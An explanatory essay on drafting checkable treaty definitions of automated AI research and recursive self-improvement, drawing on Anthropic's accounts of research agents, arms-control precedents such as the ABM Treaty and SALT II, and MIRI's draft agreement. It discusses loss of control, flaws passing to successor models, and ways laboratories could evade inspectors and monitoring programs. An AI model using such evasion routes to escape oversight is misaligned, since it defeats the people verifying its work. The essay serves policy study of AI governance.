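# Writing treaty definitions of automated AI research that inspectors can check

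## What a treaty on automated AI research would have to define

In automated AI research, AI systems do most of the research and engineering that improves AI systems. People did all of this work for most of the field's history, but by 2026 the leading AI companies had handed much of it to AI agents. These are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools, for example to run code. Governments worry most that this could lead to recursive self-improvement, a cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.

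During 2026, heads of government, campaigners and employees of the AI companies called for international control of advanced AI, and some of them asked for limits on that cycle by name. No treaty contains such limits, and nobody has yet agreed on how to word them. If states ever negotiate one, its wording will have to separate forbidden work from permitted work, and inspectors will have to tell from evidence which kind a laboratory is doing.

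### How companies build a model, and what agents now do

An AI model is, roughly, a very large set of numbers (its parameters) together with the software that uses them. Work on a new model starts with ideas, such as a different network design or a better mix of training data. Engineers write the code to implement these ideas and keep the computers running. Researchers then test the ideas in experiments, usually on small models, because testing everything at full size would cost far too much. The ideas that succeed are used in a training run, the computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, which for a leading model can occupy a large data center for weeks or months. Evaluation then tests what the model can do and how it behaves, and the results inform the next round of ideas. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. Every AI agent that does research is doing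 inference, so automated research uses computing power even when no training run is under way.

AI agents do more of the work in some of these stages than in others. According to the *Technical primer* published on November 30, 2026 by the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

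Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a more detailed account from inside a company. As of May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. In one incident, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude found the single obscure setting responsible in about two hours, a task that would normally have taken two to three days.

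Anthropic also gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The company measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing, though the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. Scribner reported in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (2026) that an OpenAI employee described a similar division of labor, in which the company has largely automated the training of experimental models and AI systems run experiments that humans direct.

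People therefore still choose the problem and judge the result. This makes a treaty harder to draft because, while code changes and training runs leave records, the choice of a problem may leave only a few people's memory of a meeting.

Recursive self-improvement is a further stage of automation, and its published definitions differ in legally important ways. Anthropic describes a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". A successor model is one that developers build with the help of an earlier model, to surpass or replace it. The AI Security Institute applies the term to full automation of the research process, with no need for human intervention. Scribner's version has a model building better versions of itself "without human guidance". Anthropic's definition covers a model that has the ability but never uses it, while the Institute's covers only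 a process that is actually taking place. A laboratory where one person approves one project a year has very little human guidance, but it does have some, so it might fall outside Scribner's definition.

The larger problem with the strict definitions is that a ban based on them would take effect too late. Anthropic says of recursive self-improvement in this sense that "we are not there yet", so the ban would forbid nothing the company does today and would start to apply only after the event it was meant to prevent. To work earlier, a treaty has to cover some of the partial automation now under way, where the boundary is much harder to find. The *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, expects improvements to compound across models, tools and the systems that connect agents. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*,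 written for the same project, Jackson considers how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement.

### Why some want limits and others reject them

The main argument for limits is that if AI does more of the research, new abilities will arrive sooner, including those useful for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The AI Security Institute warns that abilities could advance faster than people can measure them and test safeguards. Control is also a concern, because as AI systems do more of the work, each generation shapes the next one more. A hidden flaw could then pass from a model to its successors with few people in a position to notice. The Institute finds "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls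 for global action* (2026).

On July 29, 2026, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that they "could be close to automating AI research" (Arms Control Association, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*) and that progress might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

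One objection concerns the size and timing of the danger. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) accepts that the leading companies now run thousands of fairly productive agents at once. But he thinks the anxious, competitive culture around those companies amplifies every fear, and that exaggeration does harm of its own. He recalls that the main dangers people warned of in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when forecast. Someone could accept this argument and still want a treaty as insurance, though less urgently.

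No treaty definition, however precise, would resolve the United States government's objection, because it objects to international control itself. Around the time of the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, the Deccan Herald reported that Washington had rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control".

Anthropic expects that AI able to build itself could bring enormous good in science and health care, and a treaty's limits would delay some of it. Progress toward such AI might also stall without a treaty. More data and computing may not produce good research judgment, or chips and electricity may run short. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely, since none of the abilities it can measure has leveled off yet.

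### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits for AI by the end of 2026 (*Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). That deadline is now weeks away, and there is still no treaty on automated AI research.

The statement with the most political weight is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published on September 21. (Frontier models are the most capable ones.) It had 22 signatories at launch. Most were heads of state or government, including both Finland's president and its prime minister, but the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates also signed. Three days later, campaigners counted more than 27 heads of state and government. The leaders of the United States,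 China and Britain were not on the launch list. This matters because a treaty on AI research has to bind the countries where the leading laboratories are.

The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They ask United Nations members to explore creating an institution that could "enable verification" and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". They don't define these thresholds with a number, test or list of abilities. The text also doesn't mention automated AI research or recursive self-improvement.

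On September 24, 2026, during the UN General Assembly, three civil society groups, CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect, published their *Statement on RSI 2026*. They want governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". The groups point out that companies currently "set, measure, and judge their own limits", and they want governments to open negotiations at once on turning those limits into a "common, independently verified threshold". The statement names what should be limited but does not define it. The closest it comes to a definition is "AI that improves itself", and someone would also have to write a test for "safely".

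In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) makes much the same demand on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, and cites the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, in support. Brakel also wants countries to invest in hardware verification, technology for checking what computer chips are doing, so that a deal could one day include both China and the United States. According to Brakel, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed on-site inspectors. Inspecting laboratories is therefore no longer a far-fetched idea, but nobody has defined what inspectors should look for.

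In November, six governments and companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada. Its first commitment is to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering risks from "growing autonomy" and loss of control. An evaluation framework is useful groundwork, but it is a way to test models and does not limit how companies do research.

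The newest proposal is Britain's. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact", as the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He proposed four guardrails: AI does what people want and they can step in when it goes wrong; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and the public can be confident that AI is a force for good. Burnham described recursive self-improvement as AI systems that "could build themselves without human control", and spoke of development that might involve "little or no human at all". Most of the difficulty lies in separating little human involvement from none, and the announcement sets no threshold for this. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details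 of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these could conceivably include a working definition. The G20 has not so far been an obvious forum for limits. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), a G20 text from September, opens with productivity, competitiveness and growth.

This vagueness is partly tactical, since leaders who disagree about details can still sign a principle, and partly due to ignorance. The developers' letter "Pacing the Frontier," which Fortune (2026) called careful and slightly vague, says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise finds no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause.

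### How treaty verification works

A treaty binds the states that join it, which are called its parties. Companies do not join, so each party has to control the companies on its territory through its own law. Verification means checking that each party does this.

Verification usually begins with a declaration of the sites, equipment and activities that the treaty covers. A site that a party has reported and opened to checks is a declared facility; for AI, the obvious candidate is a data center. The treaty's verification body then sends inspectors, who check the declaration by reading records, counting equipment, fitting seals or meters and interviewing staff. The International Atomic Energy Agency works this way with nuclear material. A state reports how much it holds and where, and inspectors count and measure the material to see whether the amounts match the report. For undeclared sites,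 the main tool is remote sensing, such as satellite images of buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. When the findings disagree with the declaration, the verification body asks the party for an explanation, and the treaty's parties decide what to do if the explanation is inadequate.

A party cannot list its automated AI research unless the treaty defines what counts, and an inspector cannot report a violation without an observable, meaning a fact that records, equipment, interviews or remote sensing can establish. If inspectors cannot observe the forbidden activity directly, the treaty needs a proxy, an observable that stands in for it. Unlike uranium, an improvement to an AI model cannot be weighed, and a data center looks the same from the air whether it is serving customers or running research agents.

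### The parts of a prohibition

Suppose a treaty said only, "No party shall permit AI to improve AI." An inspector would need answers to at least five questions to apply it.

A treaty would have to define whom it binds. The word "permit" suggests private companies, and a government could argue that its own military laboratory needs no permission. The sentence also does not address a company that rents computers in a country outside the treaty, or volunteers who improve a freely available model at home.

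A treaty that bans AI from improving AI models would have to define which acts count as improving a model. A literal reading would cover Claude's two-hour repair of the crashing training jobs, because the repair helped to produce better models. It would also cover the agents' safety research on supervising stronger models, and arguably an AI tool that deletes duplicate pages from training data. A narrow reading would cover almost nothing, because the company could say that a human improved the model whenever an employee pressed a key to accept an agent's proposed change.

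The sample sentence has no threshold, so a single line of AI-written code would violate it. Negotiators could base a threshold on the subject of the research, how long agents work without help, which decisions a human must approve, the share of a company's computing power that goes to automated research, the training of a successor model, or what the models can do and how fast they improve. Computing power at least has a standard unit, the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The total number of FLOPs measures the size of a training run.

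A treaty would also need to define exceptions. Most governments would want to allow security repairs and safety research, and probably small university projects. The treaty can exempt a whole subject, or it can offer a safe harbour, which makes conduct lawful if it meets stated conditions. For example, a laboratory might comply by logging everything its agents do and having a named employee sign off each training run.

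Finally, the treaty has to define what counts as evidence. Someone has to keep records that inspectors can trust, and the treaty has to specify what happens when records are missing. If a gap in the logs counts as a violation, honest laboratories will sometimes be found in violation, but if it doesn't, dishonest laboratories will leave gaps to hide what they did.

A more careful draft might run as follows:

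> No party shall allow any person under its jurisdiction to use AI agents for restricted research above the threshold in Annex A, except as Annex B provides. Each party shall declare every facility where such research takes place and give inspectors the records in Annex C.

Restricted research here means research that an agreement bans or allows only under monitoring. This version mostly settles who is bound, but it leaves every other question to annexes that nobody has written. Negotiators would have to write those annexes together, because the choice of threshold affects what inspectors can check. If the threshold were set in hours of unsupervised agent work, inspectors would depend on logs that the laboratory itself keeps. If it were set in FLOP, they could use meters on the machines, but they would learn little about whether people or AI systems had done the research.

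## What makes a prohibition checkable

Suppose a treaty forbids companies from letting AI agents design new training methods without human direction. Whether inspectors could enforce this ban depends partly on their instruments, but much more on which act it forbids. A rule has to pass five separate tests, and it can be useless even if it does well on some of them.

Inspectors can check a prohibition only if the forbidden act leaves evidence. Agents that design a training method leave code, experiment logs and a record of the computing power they used, so inspectors can check that part of this rule fairly well. The words "without human direction" are harder to check, because if a manager chose the problem in an unrecorded conversation, the records may look the same as if the manager had not chosen it.

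The evidence also has to distinguish forbidden work from lawful work. A thousand short training jobs in one night could mean that agents are inventing a method, or that engineers are tuning a product for a customer. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, says that it is very difficult to distinguish types of computing job using data on hardware use, even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

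Two inspectors who see the same evidence should reach the same verdict. If one counts a weekly meeting as human direction and the other doesn't, the accused government will quote the lenient inspector. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a historical survey from the American think tank CNAS, lists clear limits among the conditions for successful arms control. Simple bans such as "no gas" have worked better than most because each state knows what the others expect of it.

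Inspectors have to reach a verdict in time for it to matter. Nuclear inspectors decide how often to visit based partly on "breakout time", roughly how long a state would need to build a weapon. There is no agreed equivalent for AI research, and the time could be short. Anthropic's agents spent 800 cumulative hours on their safety problem, which a company running a hundred agents at once would get through in eight hours.

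Finally, the laboratory has to be able to show the evidence without revealing its secrets. Agreements that might have passed the other four tests have failed because of this one.

### Transparency against security

An inspection that reassures a rival that a state is complying with a treaty can also reveal the state's secrets to that rival. Harack and colleagues explain that how serious this problem is depends on how sensitive the information is, how much the inspectors see beyond what they need, and how much the rival's spies already know. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, and one of the main reasons is that inspectors would have had to collect trade secrets from the civilian biotechnology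 industry.

The risk of inspections exposing confidential research would be serious for AI laboratories. The best evidence of who directed a piece of research is the AI agents' log, which also contains the idea, the code and every failed experiment. An inspector who reads the log to find out whether a human chose the problem would therefore also learn how the agents solved it.

Harack and colleagues propose a technical way around this. States would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centers and build a jointly checked data center that analyzes confidential records and releases only the result. They judge that states could not verify rules about data center computations today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Even then, somebody would have to program the check. The program could count operations or hours in confidential data and report the total, but it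 couldn't determine whether human direction was "meaningful" until the drafters had defined that word in terms of something countable.

### Proving that nothing is happening

A state can prove that it has a certain AI capability by demonstrating it, but it can't prove in the same way that it lacks one. Similarly, a company can show inspectors what one team does, but it can't easily show that no other team exists.

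Random sampling can miss rare violations even if inspectors judge every workload (a separate computing job) they examine correctly. Suppose a data center has run 10,000 workloads, 10 of which were forbidden. If inspectors examine 1,000 at random, they have about a 35% chance of seeing none of the forbidden ones. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would have to examine about 2,600. These figures hold only if the list of 10,000 is complete.

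Harack and colleagues describe three methods used in verification. Inspectors start from declarations, because a declaration contains a limited number of concrete, testable claims. Others, including intelligence agencies, look for omissions and contradictions in those declarations. Where the activity needs a scarce input, inspectors can account for the input instead of searching for the activity. If a party has a known stock of chips and can explain 97% of their working time, any hidden research on those chips has to fit into the other 3%. Secretly made chips would defeat this accounting, although a country that spends heavily on declared chip production has less money and fewer engineers for a secret line.

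None of these methods gives certainty. When George Shultz, the American secretary of state, asked senators to approve a missile treaty in 1988, he told them, "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification." He argued that successive layers of checks were good enough.

### When most alarms are false

Inspectors could avoid sampling by running an automatic check on all 10,000 workloads. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of the workloads are forbidden, and that the check catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On average it would raise 9.5 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so under 9% of the alarms would be real.

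The general formula is

> share of alarms that are real = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of workloads that are forbidden, c is the share of those that the check catches, and f is the share of lawful workloads that it wrongly flags. When p is tiny, f decides almost everything. A perfect detector that caught all 10 forbidden workloads but still flagged 1% of the lawful ones would raise the share only to 9.1%.

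If the 10,000 workloads are one company's output for a week, inspectors have to open about 109 cases every week, and around 100 of them concern lawful work. Companies would soon complain of harassment, with some justification. Inspectors would learn to assume that alarms are false, which would make it easier for a laboratory to cheat.

A clearer definition helps because many false alarms come from work that the definition neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes. Suppose the drafters replace "design new training methods without human direction" with a ban on any job that an agent's account launches and that changes the parameters of a model above a stated size. Inspectors can look up the account, the change and the size. If this cuts the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, there are about 10 false alarms and nearly half of all alarms are real. At 0.01%, there is one false alarm and about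 90% of alarms are real.

But the company can also read the definition and might get around it by having employees launch some of the agents' jobs from their own accounts. If 4 of the 10 harmful workloads escape the new wording this way, the check catches about 5.7 of the remaining 6. About 85% of the alarms are still real, so the system looks excellent even though inspectors miss more than four in ten of the workloads the drafters wanted to stop.

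A second check with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged workloads, would leave about 9 true alarms and 1 false one without changing the wording. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes, because two programs that both confuse product tuning with research will flag the same permitted workloads.

### How the ABM Treaty turned purposes into events

Cold War negotiators faced these problems when they tried to limit missile defenses. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet systems for shooting down long-range nuclear missiles, but neither country admitted inspectors. The State Department (1972) explained to President Nixon that each side would rely on its own "national technical means", in practice mainly satellites and radars. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's means or use deliberate concealment. The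 drafters therefore needed rules that satellites could help enforce.

Article V of the ABM Treaty bans the development, testing and deployment of ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles. Satellites can detect a launcher in the field and often a test, but not design work, so a ban on "development" is hard to verify. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, addressed this in 1972 in answer to questions from Senator Henry Jackson. He told the Senate that the ban on development began with field testing of a prototype or rough working model and did not cover earlier laboratory work. One important reason was that national technical means would have had trouble verifying the earlier stages. Smith added that the Soviet delegation read the word the same way.

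The limits of satellites therefore helped determine how the word was defined. The definition was workable, but it appeared in Senate testimony rather than in the treaty. An article in the Los Angeles Times (1986) credited Jackson with drawing the guidelines "very clearly". The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* called the field-testing line the restrictive view and cited other testimony in support of a looser one.

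Soviet negotiators tried the opposite approach in later talks on space weapons. They defined development as any activity leading to testing and deployment, including scientific research. The CIA's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* records that they gave inconsistent descriptions of the research they wanted to ban. The CIA thought this was partly because they described American weapons projects in Soviet terms, although the two countries' projects went through different stages. AI companies don't share a standard sequence of stages either, so a treaty that bans "the experimental phase" would risk the same confusion.

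Another worry was that one side might quietly give ordinary air-defense missiles the ability to stop nuclear missiles. The treaty forbids testing such equipment "in an ABM mode", a phrase open to many readings. The *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) include an American list of events that would count. A missile would qualify if, for example, someone tested it against a target that flew like a strategic ballistic missile, or to an altitude that made no sense for defense against aircraft. A radar would qualify if it measured such a target during reentry. Under this list, whether a test counts depends on flight paths, altitudes and places rather than on what the engineers intended.

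The list was only an American statement, and it had an exception for radars used for range safety or instrumentation. In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence saw a Soviet air-defense radar tracking ballistic missiles in flight. The United States raised this in the Standing Consultative Commission, which the two countries had set up for ambiguous cases. The Soviet side replied that the radar was there for range safety and instrumentation, but the tracking soon stopped. In 1978 the two governments agreed on a clarification that judges interceptors by what they have attempted, which is easier to establish than what they are able to do. According to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists, an interceptor counts as tested in an ABM mode if it has attempted an interception of the relevant kind.

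The drafters also set numerical and geographic limits. They capped the "potential" of most large phased-array radars, which scan electronically, at three million, defined as average emitted power in watts multiplied by antenna area in square meters. They confined ABM testing to agreed ranges, and the American delegation named the existing ones as White Sands, Kwajalein Atoll and Sary Shagan. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, so that they could warn of an attack but contribute little to defending the interior.

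In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, and the pictures clearly showed this radar's position and direction. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and did not admit a violation until 1989. The rule on location had worked well, but the argument lasted six years because the exception depended on the radar's purpose, which satellites could not photograph.

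### The 1985 dispute

The worst dispute over the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was about technology that hardly existed when the treaty was signed. In 1983 President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program on missile defense that included lasers and other weapons in space. A test of such a weapon in orbit would be easy enough to see, but people disagreed about whether the treaty applied to it.

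Article II of the ABM Treaty defines an ABM system by its function, stopping long-range ballistic missiles or parts of them in flight, and then lists what such systems "currently" consist of: interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Agreed Statement D covers future systems "based on other physical principles" and provides that the two sides would discuss specific limits on them. On the traditional, narrow reading, the list only gives examples, so Article V's ban on developing and testing space-based systems covers lasers too. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a broad reading, under which the list is complete and Statement D alone governs lasers. On that reading, the United States could test a laser in space, because Statement D mentions deployment but not development or testing.

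Serious arguments supported the broad reading. Senate staff argued, in a summary that Senator McConnell put on the record in *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987), that Statement D would be superfluous if Article II already covered future systems. They pointed out that Article V bans rapid reloading of launchers, which makes no sense for a laser that fires continuously. They also said the Soviet side had accepted the word "currently" only after the Americans promised to settle limits on future systems elsewhere.

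Defenders of the narrow reading could explain Statement D by pointing out that the treaty lets each side develop and test fixed, land-based systems. Lasers of that kind might therefore lawfully come to exist, and the statement sets out what happens before anyone deploys them. The negotiating record also supports the narrow reading. In September 1971 the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov agreed that the ban on mobile systems covered "any type of present or future components", and that December an American negotiator proposed the word "currently" to keep the list open. The narrow reading seems better, but in its own 1972 explanation of future systems the State Department discussed only their deployment, which left room for the argument.

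Two capable lawyers, State Department legal adviser Abraham Sofaer and Senator Sam Nunn, then studied the same secret negotiating record. Sofaer found that it supported the broad reading, while Nunn found that it supported the narrow one. A senator writing in The New York Review of Books concluded that the exercise had "resolved nothing". The Los Angeles Times reported in *ABM Review Wrong on All Counts, Nunn Says* that Sofaer conceded shortcomings in his review of the Senate's ratification record, and that Reagan kept to the narrow reading while the administration studied the law again. Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond the narrow reading.

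In April 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev suggested a more practical solution, in which experts from both countries would "agree on the list of devices" that neither could put into space, according to another account from the Federation of American Scientists. Inspectors could have used such a list without knowing what anyone had meant in 1971. The American government stayed officially committed to the broad reading, and the talks made no progress.

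The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty had a similar gap in the 1990s. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, the treaty limited ABM systems but not defenses against shorter-range missiles, and it had no precise line between the two. Negotiators drew one in 1997 by setting maximum speeds and ranges for the target missiles in tests, but those agreements never took effect. Hildreth's *The Reagan Administration Posture Toward the ABM Treaty* (1987) notes that any party could also leave on six months' notice. President George W. Bush gave that notice on December 13, 2001.

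### Counting what nobody can see

SALT II, the Soviet-American treaty of 1979 on long-range nuclear weapons, never formally took effect either, but its drafters solved two problems of observation. The treaty set a limit of 1,200 on launchers for missiles with multiple, separately aimed warheads, but satellites can't count the warheads under a missile's nose cone. The drafters therefore used a type rule: once a country had flight-tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them. The other problem was that some launchers were hard to tell apart. At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in Ukraine, silos for single-warhead missiles looked much like silos for multiple-warhead ones, so the Soviet Union agreed to count them all as multiple-warhead silos.

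The type rule deliberately overcounts so that nobody has to look inside a missile. A country that wants a lower count has to avoid the test. SALT II also banned encrypting the data that missiles broadcast during test flights wherever encryption would impede verification, because the other side needed those broadcasts to see what a test had involved.

Aircraft were the other problem, because the Soviet Union had tankers and patrol planes built on the same airframes as its heavy bombers. The treaty excused such a plane from the bomber count if it had "functionally related observable differences". These were visible features that showed whether the plane could do a bomber's job, such as missing bomb-bay doors rather than a different coat of paint. The Soviet Union promised to give 31 existing tankers such differences within six months of the treaty taking effect. The United States Air Force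 later fitted distinctive curved fairings to the wings of its B-52G bombers that carried cruise missiles. The fairings were little more than labels, but they were useful because they marked planes that counted against a stricter limit, and no country would gain by adding them to a plane that didn't carry cruise missiles.

### What AI research has instead of a field test

A missile has to leave the laboratory to be useful, and its first flight takes place outdoors on a known range, where other countries can watch. AI research has no comparable moment, because an agent can propose an idea, write the code, test it on a small model and apply the result to a large one without anything leaving the building, and the same chips may be serving customers an hour later.

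The nearest equivalent in AI is a large training run, which takes weeks and a lot of electricity. But much of the automated research is finished by then, and some improvements, such as better tools for agents or cheaper inference, need no large run. The 1972 negotiators could leave laboratory work alone because an interceptor in a laboratory cannot protect a city, and a nationwide defense would have taken years to build. In AI, people want to limit the laboratory work itself, and a finished model can be running in thousands of copies within a day.

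The SALT II techniques carry over only partly. A type rule would treat every copy of a model as a research agent once any copy had done restricted research. That would cover nearly every leading model, because companies use the same general-purpose models for research and for ordinary customers. A functional difference is more promising. A company could run its customer-service agents without access to training code or to the computers that train models, and inspectors could check those permissions. But a system administrator can restore those permissions in a few seconds, whereas the Soviet Union would have needed months and a hangar to turn a modified tanker back into a bomber.

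## Defining the ban by research subject, and the exceptions it needs

A treaty could ban research on named subjects, whether people or AI systems do it. If it bans the development of new training algorithms, a laboratory that develops one violates the treaty, and inspectors don't have to find out whether a manager or an AI agent had the idea. But the ban also covers research that people do without AI, so it is far broader than a ban on automated AI research.

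The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has written such a ban in treaty language. The first version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied a book in 2025. That November MIRI published a revised text, which it called an agreement and built around the United States and China. The revised text later appeared in conference proceedings as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

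MIRI also wants to cap the size of training runs, but a cap alone would become less effective every year. According to the commentary on the agreement, the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. A run just under the cap would therefore produce a better model each year unless the treaty also slowed the research behind that trend.

### From any improvement to a "material" one

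Article I of the earliest draft bars each party from permitting activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). MIRI defines ASI in Article II as an AI capable enough to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No such system exists and nobody knows which discoveries would lead to one, so an inspector can't measure how far an experiment has advanced toward it.

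For training runs, MIRI avoids this problem by presuming that AI development that breaks the training limits without authorization is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. For research, MIRI relies on a list of subjects, which became much narrower between the earliest text of *Article VIII* and the November agreement.

| Subject | Earliest text, 2025 | Agreement, November 2025 |
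|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any gain in ability or efficiency | Significant gains toward superintelligence, or dramatic cuts in computing |
| Training spread over many sites | All methods, plus any suited to consumer hardware | Methods that would allow superintelligence outside monitored sites, or that evade the training limits |
| AI other than machine learning | All research | All research |
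| Making and designing AI chips | Any advance | Any advance |
| Specific applications, such as medicine | No exception | Permitted if they don't advance general abilities |

A later revision narrowed the list again. It only keeps open the option of restricting other kinds of AI if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence, and MIRI's 2026 *Summary* does not list them.

Under the earliest wording, restricted research would include a new optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training) that saved 1% of the computing. That is strict, but inspectors could apply it because they would only have to show some improvement. The agreement covers only training methods that would "significantly increase" abilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computing needed. This spares a lot of harmless work, but inspectors would need numerical thresholds, which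 the text doesn't give.

If each change that a company makes cuts the computing needed by 5%, 22 successive changes cut the total by more than two thirds, which is a year of progress at the historical rate. Agents that test hundreds of small changes a week could easily make progress this way. Drafters could count the total saving since the treaty took effect, measured on a standard training task, but the ban would then depend on the speed of progress as well as the research subject.

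The list also omits some ways of improving automated research. MIRI's definition of training methods includes network designs, data generation and ways of dividing work among chips, but excludes anything that leaves a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting (writing instructions for a finished model). A company could therefore give its research agents better instructions and tools, and perhaps double their output, without doing research on a listed subject. However, the commentary on the agreement treats advances in inference algorithms as restricted. If the parties disagreed about this, one would cite the text and the other the commentary, much as American lawyers did with the ABM Treaty.

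### Who decides, and how anyone would know

Work on a listed subject would be restricted but not necessarily banned. MIRI's treaty would create a Research Controls division, with a representative from each party, to classify each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Laboratories could continue controlled research under monitoring. No party could allow banned research, or assist it by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. MIRI does not say which listed subjects belong in which class, so on the treaty's first day a laboratory working on optimizers might not know whether its restricted work was legal.

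The division would also answer questions from researchers, companies and governments about the boundary. This may be the most useful part of the design, because an engineer who isn't sure could ask before starting, and the answers would build up into a set of worked examples.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) takes this further in a catalog of 28 ways to check a research ban. High-risk laboratories would register their research plans in advance. They could then no longer claim to have broken the ban by accident, because any violation would mean that the reviewers had made a mistake or the laboratory had evaded registration. Scher admits that the effects of research are inherently hard to predict, but a reviewer would have to predict them to judge whether a plan would "materially advance" anything.

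MIRI cites the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as its precedent for restricting knowledge itself. The law makes information about making atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, unless the government releases it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this is compatible with free speech. It might have done so in 1979, when the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case. A ban on publishing AI research could raise the question again.

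MIRI's *Article IX* covers verification. Each country would have an agency that stays in touch with researchers in neighboring fields, punishes violations and gives people a secure way to report accidental discoveries. International checks could include interviews with researchers and auditors stationed inside selected companies. The 2025 texts also allowed monitoring of researchers' employment and whereabouts, but a later revision no longer included monitoring their whereabouts.

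Most of these checks track people, which makes sense while few people can do the work. Scher estimates that tens of thousands could help advance frontier AI. But AI agents have no employment history, and investigators can't approach them at a conference. Scher points out that once AI can do the research, a secret project needs only computing power, not human experts who might reveal it.

Secret research might not need much computing power either. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight of Nvidia's H100 AI chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory would eventually want a big data center, which is easier to detect.

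Scher favors using a program at declared laboratories to review code and what agents read and write. The program could report a suspected violation without showing inspectors the rest of the code. Recording everything an agent does also raises fewer legal and moral objections than recording everything an employee does. The program would still need a definition to apply, and a definition containing the word "significantly" would produce many of the false alarms that overwhelm inspectors.

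### A list of permitted methods

The November agreement added a list of approved training methods, called an allowlist, and medium-sized training runs may use only these methods. Before such a run starts, the laboratory has to show its code and data to the treaty's technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. If the inspectors find a method that isn't on the list, they can stop the run, and the method is evidence that somebody has done restricted research.

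Comparing code with a list is much easier than predicting where an idea will lead. An allowlist also helps against secret laboratories. Scher expects a cheater to develop methods on a small hidden cluster and then try to use them on a large monitored one, where the code would reveal the violation. The allowlist can't stop anyone who both invents and uses a method at hidden sites.

It can be hard to decide whether two methods are the same. Suppose the list includes a standard optimizer, and an agent discovers that changing one of its settings gradually during training saves 10% of the computing. The company will call this tuning, but an inspector could call it a new method. Broad entries on the list will cover a lot of research, while narrow ones will leave something unlisted in almost every training run.

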